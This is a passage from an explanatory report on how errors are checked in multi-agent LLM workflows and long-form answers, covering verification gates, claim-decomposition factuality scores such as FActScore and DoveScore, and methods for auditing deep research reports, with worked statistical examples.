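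The design also favours early gates, because every error was introduced before the first gate. A gate after the researcher can't catch the analyst's miscalculation or a cause the writer made up. Real failures often start early, as Wang and colleagues found when they traced failed runs, but a team should measure where errors enter its own workflow before it removes the later gates.

### Gates without an answer key

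The number matcher already had the correct values, an advantage that a real workflow lacks. Anyone who had all of those values could put them directly in the report.

The closest evidence for a gate without references is Singh and Pawar's test of five models as judges of the researcher's text. The models caught between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5) of the planted errors. The four models with results by type found 71% to 98% of the false percentages but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts, which more often looked plausible. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for these judges, which matters because a judge that flagged every number would catch every error. Some models may also have remembered the figures from the public filings, which they could not do with a newly published filing.

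A gate can catch many errors without an answer key if it has the right input. After the researcher's stage, software can search the filing for every figure in the text. It would find that $71.2 billion isn't there, though it might accept a figure from the wrong year. After the analyst's stage, code can recalculate each growth rate, and after the writer's stage, it can check that every number in the prose also appears in the analysis. Only the first of these checks can catch the Boeing error, because it has access to the filing. The other two would pass it, since 8.3% follows correctly from the false figure.

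*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system that writes such checks automatically. A planner model splits a task into subtasks and writes the criteria each output must meet. The criteria are short Python tests where possible, and otherwise instructions for a model that judges the output. If an output fails, the agent gets the reason and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner makes a new plan.

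Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o mini for the subtasks. They compared VERIMAP with the same kind of system without checks, with one whose generic checker received only the subtask's instructions and context, and with a single GPT-4.1 agent. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | No checks | Generic checker | VERIMAP | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
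| Questions about news articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Simple programming | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Hard programming | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

Checks tailored to the subtask clearly helped the workflow, most of all in hard programming and Olympiad mathematics. Much of that gain only made up for what the system lost by splitting the work among weaker agents, since a single GPT-4.1 agent did almost as well on the Olympiad problems. On the news questions, where nearly all the criteria were instructions to a judge rather than code, VERIMAP barely beat the generic checker. It scored 10 percentage points below the generic checker when o3 was the planner, and 14 points below when Claude Sonnet 4 was.

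The checks also let many errors through. With the generic checker, 71.6% of hard programming tasks ended in a wrong result, and the checker had accepted every one. VERIMAP accepted wrong results in only 23.0% of tasks, but it rejected correct programs in 21.6%. On the Olympiad problems, VERIMAP got 58.8% wrong and accepted a wrong answer in 55.4%, so nearly all the remaining errors had passed their checks. That share understates how many errors the checks caught, because retries and new plans had already removed many of the detectable ones, leaving mostly errors that the checks couldn't detect. A pass after several rounds of correction is therefore weaker evidence than the checker's original catch rate suggests.

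### Passing sources along with the text

One of VERIMAP's successes depended on what information the checker received. The problem asked for a value of x that never solves a given equation, whatever the value of another number, a. An agent derived a formula for a and concluded that both 2 and −2 qualified, but −2 solves the original equation for every value of a. The generic checker received only the previous step and accepted the wrong answer. VERIMAP's plan also gave its checker the original equation, and a Python test found the error.

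The agents that do the work need the original information too. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a workflow loses when its later stages can't see the original problem. The researchers ran the same stages with the same instructions on 21 open-weight models, and varied only whether each stage also received the original problem. In the worst case, a four-stage workflow using Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of a set of mathematics problems when the later stages couldn't see the original problem, and 55.5% when they could. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%.

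The loss was greatest where a stage condensed the problem into a list of quantities. In a three-stage version of the Gemma workflow, telling that stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0. Bu and colleagues also tested which stage should see the problem again if only one can. For all seven models, showing it to the stage after the condensed handoff worked better than showing it to the stage before. In the financial workflow, this suggests giving the analyst the relevant page of the filing as well as the researcher's summary. A company filing is much longer than a maths problem, however, so passing on the whole filing would often use far more tokens than passing on the whole problem did in these tests.

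A handoff can also carry a record of where each claim came from. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims through five stages, each of which summarised the claim for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset and were labelled as having too little evidence to confirm or refute them. When one model handled all five stages and passed on only text, 62.7% of the claims still had the same meaning at the end. Passing on each claim's source, evidence, support status and history as well raised the share to 97.0%. In a chain of five different models, the same change raised it from 31.3% to 95.7%.

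These numbers measure how well the claims kept their meaning, not whether they were true. With such a record, Boeing's $71.2 billion would probably have reached the reviewer unchanged, with a reference that someone could look up. The reviewer would still have needed access to the filing to find the mistake. Cao and Dou used small models and did not test the parts of the record separately, so the benefit may come mostly from a format that encourages agents to copy a claim instead of rewriting it.

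### Layout and cost

Another way to place a check is to pass all messages through a coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five layouts across 260 combinations of layout, model and benchmark. With a single agent set at 1, it reports an error amplification of 17.2 for agents that work separately, 7.8 for agents that debate with one another, 5.1 for a mixture of coordinator and debate, and 4.4 for a central coordinator.

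The 17.2 figure is poor evidence about how errors grow from one stage to the next. It estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produce, and doesn't mean that separate agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Separate agents failed 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for a single agent and 53.7% for centrally coordinated teams, so they failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues also found no significant link between error amplification and success after accounting for other features of the systems. Separate agents also don't form a chain, because they work in parallel and software joins their outputs.

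The type of task mattered more than these multipliers suggest. A central coordinator raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on earlier ones, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Agents with a coordinator did preserve information better, failing to use an established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline. But a team can't assume that this benefit will outweigh the harm from splitting up a task whose steps depend on one another.

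Checking every step can also add a lot of cost for little gain. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) had a coding agent propose several actions at each step and used a verifier to choose among them. With three proposals per step, the share of tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 76.2%, while the total cost more than doubled. With five, the share was 76.0% and the cost was 2.3 times the original. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that turns written problems into mathematical optimisation models, instead places its checks before the coding and debugging stages. The checks use far fewer tokens than the modelling and coding, and they can find a logical error before the system writes code that depends on it.

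In the pay workflow, the most careful check therefore belongs right after the extract stage, where someone can still compare the wage bill and headcount directly with the annual report. Every later stage depends on those figures. Recalculating the change in average pay takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing every time. The review stage should receive the relevant pages of the annual report along with the paragraph. Its check should use a different model or method from the earlier one, so that the two are less likely to miss the same mistake.

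## Long answers checked claim by claim

The review stage of the pay workflow has to judge a paragraph without a single correct version to compare it with. The standard solution is to split the paragraph into claims, single statements that someone can check separately, and treat each one as a small component.

A claim checker might be given this two-sentence answer: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911." It first splits the answer into four claims, about the birthplace, the birth year and each prize. It then replaces "she" with "Marie Curie" so that each claim can be understood alone. Next it searches for evidence, for instance in an encyclopedia, and a model compares each claim with the results. The evidence supports three of the four claims but not the last, because the 1911 prize was in chemistry. The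 checker combines these verdicts into a score of 75%.

That score depends partly on arbitrary choices about how to split the answer into claims. If the checker had split the last claim into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" and "Her 1911 prize was in Medicine", the same answer would have scored 80%.

### From biographies to any long answer

*FActScore* (2023) introduced the best-known version of the method and applied it to biographies. It checks each claim against Wikipedia and reports the share that is supported. This measures precision but not recall, so a model that writes one safe sentence can score 100%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states that the method assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim counts equally, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

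SAFE, which followed in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Its accompanying score, F1@K, also rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims, with K set from the length that people prefer, as *HalluLens* (2025) explains. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, recall is the number of supported claims divided by K (at most 1), and

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

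Both methods try to verify everything in an answer, including opinions and advice. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) checks only claims that someone could plausibly prove true or false. Human evaluators found the claims it extracted more sensible than those of competing methods across eight kinds of text. Opinions, instructions and other non-factual sentences made up about 15% of the sentences in 500 Chinese answers that people sorted for *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024).

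*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with human judgement. Three people with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies, and the majority verdict was treated as correct. Zhao and colleagues also tested their own method, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

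| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore's result is low partly because it checked claims against a single Wikipedia page, while the annotators could use any source. Agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims were true. If 90% were true, a checker that passed every claim would agree with the annotators 90% of the time without catching any false claims.

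Much of the work in 2025 went into speed. VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, which takes around 100 seconds. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, after a search on each sentence. It was 6.6 times as fast, and its scores for individual answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. It matched less closely on individual claims, reproducing 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, giving 18% a different verdict and leaving out 15%. It is therefore better suited to ranking models than to helping an editor find which sentence to fix.

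Researchers have also trained the model that splits a text into claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Llama model both for well-formed claims and for splits that led a separate checker to the right verdict. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good texts accepted and the share of bad texts rejected, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Their model reached 71.4% across six tests, compared with 69.6% for VeriScore's splitting method and 64.3% for FActScore's.

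Judging a text from its claims was far harder for whole answers than for short passages, a difference those averages don't show. The trained model scored between 73% and 82% on passages of one or a few sentences, but only about 56% on two collections of complete chatbot answers. No method in the comparison reached 60% on either collection. The checker in these tests was a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do much better.

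### Mistakes inside the checker

A claim checker is itself a workflow, so mistakes in splitting, rewriting, searching and judging compound as they do in any other chain. The first mistake can occur when the checker splits an answer into claims. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o split the false claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches into two claims, that Ronaldo has a team and that he and his team lost all those matches. The first is true and the second is false, so averaging the two verdicts would give the false sentence a score of 50%.

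Zheng and Lee also ran the same 7-billion-parameter checker on whole claims and on split ones, with the evidence supplied in both cases. Its average score was 73.3 on whole claims and 65.7 on split ones. The score fell most, from 67.0 to 53.1, on claims that take four linked pieces of evidence to settle, which splitting is supposed to make easier. A likely reason is that splitting removes the links that identify who or what each part is about.

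Smaller claims aren't always easier to judge, either. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that each checker is most confident at a particular claim size. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, that size was two facts. Lu and colleagues trained a system to keep splitting claims only while the checker's confidence rises, and report that this increased accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. But on one of the collections of chatbot answers, Magomere and colleagues found that this system produced fewer than two claims per answer, so a false detail could go unnoticed among true ones. The system accepted 94% of the good answers but rejected only 8% of the bad ones.

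Missing context has a bigger effect on the score. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) took biographies written by 12 language models and changed only how the checker prepared the claims. The checker found support for 33.0% of bare claims, such as "She has appeared in several television series", and 46.0% of claims after a model had added the missing names and details. Their own method, DnDScore, shows the checker both the short claim and its context but has it judge only the short claim. This gave scores between 41.5% and 61.5%, depending on how they prepared the claims. Wanner and colleagues did not compare these scores with human verdicts, so the highest one isn't necessarily the most accurate.

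Most of the changed verdicts went from false to true, because a checker often finds no support for a claim with an unresolved pronoun such as "she". In one comparison, added context changed the verdict from false to true for 16.3% of all claims and from true to false for 3.3%. Some of the changes to false corrected real mistakes. For example, "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" was judged true until the context identified the sitcom, which was the wrong one. But the rewriting can also introduce errors. A claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his career was judged true until the rewriting model added another wrestler's real name and the checker rejected the whole sentence. DnDScore avoided that mistake because its verdict didn't cover the added name.

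An "unsupported" verdict often means only that the search found no evidence, and the claim may still be clear and true. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't say so, though the film's page does. In *FACTREASONER*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) checked the same answers to history questions against two sources. One version of their checker found support for 45% of claims in Wikipedia and for 76% in Google results.

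### Correcting for an imperfect checker

When a checker passes some unsupported claims and flags some supported ones, the errors can cancel out in the overall percentage. Marinescu and colleagues ran FActScore's checking prompt with Llama 3.1 70B on biographies in which human annotators had found 62% of the claims supported. The model's estimate was 59%, but its verdicts on individual claims were much less accurate, with an F1 of 0.73 out of 1. It had passed many unsupported claims and flagged a similar number of supported ones.

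If a team knows its checker's error rates, it can correct the total. Let q be the true share of correct claims, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. The checker passes the correct claims that it doesn't wrongly flag, plus the false ones it misses:

share passed = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − c)

Solving for q gives

q = (share passed − (1 − c)) / (c − f)

Suppose a checker passes 90% of the claims in a set of reports, catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Then the share of claims that are true is q = (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 92%. Of 1,000 claims, 923 are true and 77 are false. The checker passes 877 of the true claims and 23 of the false ones, which gives the observed 900. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

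With this checker, the two errors balance when about 86% of claims are true. The raw score understates accuracy above that level, as in this example, and overstates it below. Differences between models also look smaller than they are, because each additional percentage point of true claims raises the raw score by only 0.65 points.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 88%, and at 10% it would rise to 100%. A team would have to label a fairly large sample by hand to tell these cases apart. The sample should also resemble the texts the team wants to score, since a checker tuned on biographies of film stars may raise many more false alarms on obscure companies.

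When errors are rare, individual flags are unreliable even if the total has been corrected perfectly. Suppose the same checker reviews 1,000 claims, of which 20 (2%) are false. It flags 14 of the false claims and 49 of the 980 true ones, so nearly four in five of its 63 flags are false alarms. In the biographies above, where 38% of claims were unsupported, only about one flag in ten would have been a false alarm. As the writing model makes fewer errors, a larger share of an unchanged checker's flags will be false alarms.

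Such a checker can still save a lot of work. A person who looks up the 63 flagged claims finds 14 of the 20 errors without having to check the other 937 claims. Letting a model rewrite every flagged claim automatically is much riskier, as with any gate that raises many false alarms.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose two answers explain how to take a medicine. Answer A makes 20 claims, and its only error is the dose. Answer B makes 10 claims and gets the dose right, but gets two details of the drug's history wrong.

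| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 95% | 80% |
| F1@K, with K = 20 | 95% | 53% |
| All claims must hold | fails | fails |
| Weighted, with the dose worth half | 50% | 89% |

Answer A scores higher on the average, though it could hurt someone. It wins by a wider margin on F1@K because it is longer. B scores higher under the weighted rule, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the right ones depend on how the reader wants to use the answer, so a pharmacist would weight these claims differently from a historian.

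Requiring every claim to hold makes sense for a single sentence, and both Lu and colleagues and Magomere and colleagues use that rule for short texts. In a long answer, however, even a small chance of error in each claim adds up. If claims are independent, an answer with 50 claims that are each 99% likely to be true has a 61% chance of being entirely true, while one with five claims at 95% each has a 77% chance. The strict rule therefore favours the short answer, even though the long one has the higher average accuracy. Checker errors make the rule stricter still, since a checker that wrongly flags 5% of true claims would reject almost two-thirds of entirely correct answers with 20 claims.

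Magomere and colleagues score a long answer by the harmonic mean of the checker's confidence in each claim, and accept the answer if the score is above 0.5. The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single low value pulls it down sharply. If the checker gives true claims a confidence of 0.95 and false ones 0.05, one false claim in an answer with ten claims leaves the ordinary average at 0.86 but lowers the harmonic mean to 0.34, and the answer is rejected. With 30 claims, one false claim lowers the harmonic mean only to 0.59, and the answer is accepted. The answers in one of their two chatbot collections averaged about 31 claims each, so the rule may account for some of the weak results there.

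FactReasoner, Marinescu and colleagues' system, starts with even odds that a claim is true and adjusts them for each passage of evidence. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The first passage multiplies the odds by about 4 and the second divides them by about 9, which leaves odds of roughly 4 to 9. With a small allowance for unreliable passages, the claim has a 32% chance of being true. If a third passage contradicts the second, the chance rises to 59%.

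On the human-labelled biographies, FactReasoner reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's prompt. Most of that improvement seems to come from comparing each claim with the passages found for every claim in the answer, rather than from the more complex treatment of conflicting evidence. A version that used only the passages found for the claim being checked scored 0.71. Using all the passages raised the score to 0.83, because a search about one claim often turns up the answer to another. Modelling how the passages relate to one another added nothing further on this test, where most of the related passages agreed.

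FactReasoner also doesn't model how the claims relate to one another. It links claims to evidence and pieces of evidence to each other, then scores the answer by the share of claims that are more likely true than false. Two claims that can't both be true of the same person would still get separate verdicts.

### Why longer answers are less accurate

Zhao and colleagues developed BAFE to find out whether longer answers contain a larger share of errors. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words. It fell less for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

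With this four-point drop, the share of unsupported claims in the biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the density of claims stays the same, a biography five times as long contains nearly nine times as many unsupported claims.

Three explanations seemed plausible. An early error might lead to later ones, the growing text might make the model less accurate, or the model might run out of things it knows well.

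To test whether errors spread, Zhao and colleagues planted a mistake in the first sentence of a biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. The share of supported claims fell from 97.1% to 83.0% in the first sentence and by half a percentage point in the second. Across all the later sentences, it was slightly higher than without the planted mistake. In biographies without a planted mistake, an unsupported claim made the next claim a little more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect did not extend beyond that next claim.

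This looks very different from the running sum and the financial report, where planted errors did lasting damage. The tasks probably explain the difference. Each new total depends on the previous one, and an analyst's growth rate depends on the researcher's figures, but hardly anything in a biography depends on whether an actor was born on the 13th or the 14th of July. A wrong profession in the first sentence might well have affected much more of the text. The experiment is good evidence that minor factual slips don't accumulate in biographies, but weaker evidence that they don't accumulate in reports that build an argument.

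The test of the second explanation had the model write a section on the person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. Lengthening the first section from about 100 to more than 400 words changed the accuracy of the career section by no more than 0.3 points. So the amount of preceding text didn't matter at these lengths, which are short compared with what current models can handle.

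The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues compared biographies with 400 words on one topic to biographies with 200 words on each of two, balancing the groups so that both covered the same topics. Spreading the words over two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, for instance, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. When asked for 400 words about someone's childhood, the model apparently ran out of reliable facts and filled the space with guesses.

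This explanation is probably right for these biographies, though the checker could produce part of the pattern. Claims become more obscure the further a biography goes into someone's childhood, and a search is less likely to confirm an obscure claim even if it is true. The experiments also covered only GPT-4o writing from memory. An agent that searches as it writes can look up more facts, so its accuracy may depend more on how much its sources contain than on how much the model knows.

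### True claims that make a false account

A text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football coach. The biography combined the swimmer's birth year, 1936, with the coach's year of death, 1970. Wikipedia supports both claims, so the biography got a FActScore of 100%, even though it describes a person who never existed. Replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley" doesn't help, because both men have that name.

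Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names, which belonged to 4.6 people each on average, and gave the models passages from Wikipedia that often covered several of them. They also proposed a remedy called D-FActScore. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies per model:

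| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama did better than Tulu on the first score but worse on the second. It copied more sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims very accurate, but it was worse at keeping people with the same name apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models the same way the annotators did, though its scores were up to 8 points higher.

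The order of events can mislead in the same way, even when every event in the text happened. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a text puts the outing first, Mike's violence looks like a reaction to it, and part of the blame moves to Amy.

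The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with several reordered versions. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent text in the shuffled order. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, compared with only 5% to 15% in the hardest. People who read a sample confirmed that nearly all the new texts changed the meaning while keeping the individual events intact.

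The test measured how often a checker scored the true summary above a misleading one, so guessing gets 50%. FActScore got 50.5%. The best existing method that checks a text piece by piece, which uses sentences instead of smaller claims, reached 56.6%. GPT-4o mini did better, at 64.2%, when it compared the whole text with the source, because splitting the text had removed information the checker needed.

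The proposed remedy, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. It checks both kinds of claim, then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

score = share of events × accuracy of events × order score + share of descriptions × accuracy of descriptions

The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If 80% of the claims are events, every claim is true and 60% of the pairs are reversed, DoveScore gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.52, while FActScore gives 1. DoveScore reached 65.3% on the benchmark, almost 15 points better than FActScore with the same underlying model, but only one point better than letting that model read the whole text. On the hardest versions it got 57.9%, slightly less than Qwen3-32B got by reading the whole text. These tests all used GPT-4o mini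 or open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so today's best models may do better.

Each remedy restores one kind of connection between claims. D-FActScore checks whether the claims are about the same person, and DoveScore checks whether they come in the right order. Chiang and Lee note that their method doesn't address false causes. For example, a sentence could say that Tokyo has 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, and both halves would pass when checked separately. The splitting model that Magomere and colleagues trained is meant to keep such connections inside the claim, which works if the text states them with a word like "because".

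Often, though, the text leaves readers to infer how its claims are connected. Suppose the pay workflow writes that the company signed a new agreement with its unions in 2024, and that average pay was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Both claims are true, they concern the same company, and they are in the right order. Most readers will conclude that the agreement raised people's pay. If average pay rose only because the company closed its call centre and dismissed its lowest-paid staff, that conclusion is wrong. Neither D-FActScore nor DoveScore would lower the paragraph's score for this.

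## Deep research reports: what claim checks miss

A deep research report is a long, cited report that an AI agent writes after finding and reading many sources. It can easily contain 300 claims. If each claim is 99% likely to be true and errors are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Almost every report of this length will therefore contain errors, about three on average. It is more useful to ask which errors matter than whether there are any.

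Suppose a town council asks for a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Getting a bus manufacturer's founding year wrong wouldn't change the council's decision, but overstating how far the buses can drive in winter could lead the council to buy buses that can't finish their routes.

### Choosing which claims to check

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied how reliably people and AI systems check deep research reports. In a pilot, they found that checking one difficult claim could take hours, so checking all 300 claims is rarely practical.

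Suppose the council's analyst picks 60 claims at random, checks them and finds no error. If 5% of the claims in the report were wrong, a sample of 60 would still be clean about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The clean sample therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 5%, or some 15 errors in the report. In general, the highest error rate that remains plausible after a clean random sample, at the usual 95% confidence, is roughly

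3 / number of claims checked

For a report of exactly 300 claims, the limit is slightly lower, about 13 errors, because the analyst has already found a fifth of the claims correct. But if the report contains only three errors, the analyst would have to check about 190 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Random sampling also puts much of the checking effort into claims that hardly matter. Huang and colleagues instead chose claims by importance and risk. They rated importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the main conclusion would collapse without the claim). Their example quotas take 40% of the sample from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and nothing from level 1. In a sample of 40 claims, roughly the number they took from each report, that is 16, 14, 8 and 2. Within each level, claims that an automatic checker flags as doubtful are more likely to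 be chosen.

Such a sample should find more of the errors that matter, but its error rate can't be used as the error rate for the whole report. Suppose an automatic checker flags 30 of the 300 claims as doubtful. The analyst checks all 30, plus 30 of the other 270, and finds nine errors among the flagged claims and one among the unflagged claims. That is 10 errors in 60 claims, or 17%. But each unflagged claim in the sample represents nine in the report, so the one error found there counts as nine. Adding the nine errors among the flagged claims gives an estimate of 18 errors in the whole report, or 6%.

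In DeepFact, 27% of the test claims that Huang and colleagues had not altered were unsupported. The share in the full reports was probably lower, because they favoured claims that an automatic checker doubted when selecting test claims.

### What a citation check can show

People often merge three questions about a report: whether the cited source says what the report claims, whether the claim is true, and whether the report as a whole answers the reader's question well. The council's report might cite a manufacturer's brochure for the claim that electric buses lose 15% of their range in winter. The brochure may give that figure even though independent tests found a loss of 35%. Even with the correct figure, the council could still make a bad decision if the report never mentions that the depot needs a new power connection.

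A citation check only tests whether the cited source supports the claim. It skips sentences without a citation, which often contain the agent's own synthesis of several sources. It also passes a claim whose source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious heart problems in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports it. A 2024 study with a longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, though it counted a broader range of conditions. The claim would pass a check against the 2011 study, but a reader would still want to know about the later one.

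For this reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, checked statements against the web whether or not they had a citation. Nine commercial systems each wrote 100 reports. An AI agent picked out statements about things like numbers, dates and events, searched for evidence, and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. The table shows six of the systems:

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
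|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 76% | 7% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 61% | 11% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 61 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

These figures measure only whether statements are true, and a true statement can cite a page that doesn't mention it. They also describe products from August to November 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The pattern across systems is more informative than their ranking. In every system, unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones, so a reader would more often meet a claim that nobody could confirm than one that evidence contradicts. Counting errors per report can mislead. DeepSeek made fewer wrong statements per report than Gemini (1.8 versus 4.2) only because its reports were so short.

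The checker itself is far from perfect. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and its verdicts matched theirs on 73%, counting wrong and unknown as the same verdict. A person assisted by GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 14. The checker may be more accurate than the experts, or GPT-5.2 may have influenced the person to favour another AI system's verdicts.

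### How many errors do specialists catch?

Huang and colleagues tested human checkers under conditions that should have suited them. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in areas where they had published as first author. Three AI systems wrote two reports each, and the student chose the report from each system that they felt most confident about checking.

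Nearly a quarter of the claims they had to judge were hidden tests with known answers. To make a false one, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and changed it. This is much cheaper than searching for natural errors, because they only had to confirm that their own change had made the sentence wrong. They imitated three kinds of error that they had seen AI systems make:

| Kind of error | Original sentence | Planted version |
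|---|---|---|
| Collecting: the source is invented, irrelevant or attached to the wrong claim | Credits one finding on resistance genes in soil to a 2025 paper and another to a 2012 paper | Swaps the two papers |
| Analysing: the agent misreads the evidence or combines it wrongly | About one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalising: the claim goes further than the evidence | Persistence was among the factors behind language learners' listening scores | It was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence |

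The true test claims were sentences with a citation and a narrow factual point. A model and then a person compared each one with its cited source. The specialists knew the task contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They reported high confidence in their answers but got only 60.8% of the test claims right.

The 60.8% mostly measures how many planted errors the specialists caught, because the researchers planted four false claims for every true one. The final set contained 120 false claims and 23 true ones, so rejecting every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, and accepting every claim would have scored 16%.

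The score corresponds to 87 correct verdicts out of 143. The specialists caught between 53% of the 120 false claims, if they accepted all 23 true ones, and 73%, if they rejected all the true ones. The real catch rate is probably near the lower limit. If they accepted 21 of the true claims, for example, they caught 66 false ones, or 55%. With those error rates, they would be right about 80% of the time on a set of claims where 27% are unsupported. So the result doesn't mean that specialists misjudge two claims in five in an ordinary report.

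The 55% catch rate suggests that specialists miss many of the errors. At that rate, the council's clean sample of 60 claims would be compatible with about 27 errors in the report instead of 15. However, the estimate comes from only five specialists, because the test set contains 15 reports, at three per specialist. The planted errors were also deliberately subtle, and natural ones may be easier or harder to notice.

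### Audit-then-score

Asking several experts and taking the majority view, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, worked poorly in the pilot. Even a small difference in specialty slowed experts down and led to more mistakes. A second checker also often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without improving accuracy.

Huang and colleagues propose a different procedure, audit-then-score. Experts first label the claims alone. An AI agent then judges the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with the experts, it must submit its verdict with reasons and evidence. An expert compares these with the reasons for the existing label and accepts the change only if the agent's case is stronger. The researchers score the agent only after this audit, using the corrected labels. A better agent then challenges the new labels in the same way.

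The specialists went through three such rounds with increasingly capable agents. Their accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to about 80%, 86% and finally 90.9%. The audits took only about a third of the total expert time because each round left fewer disputes.

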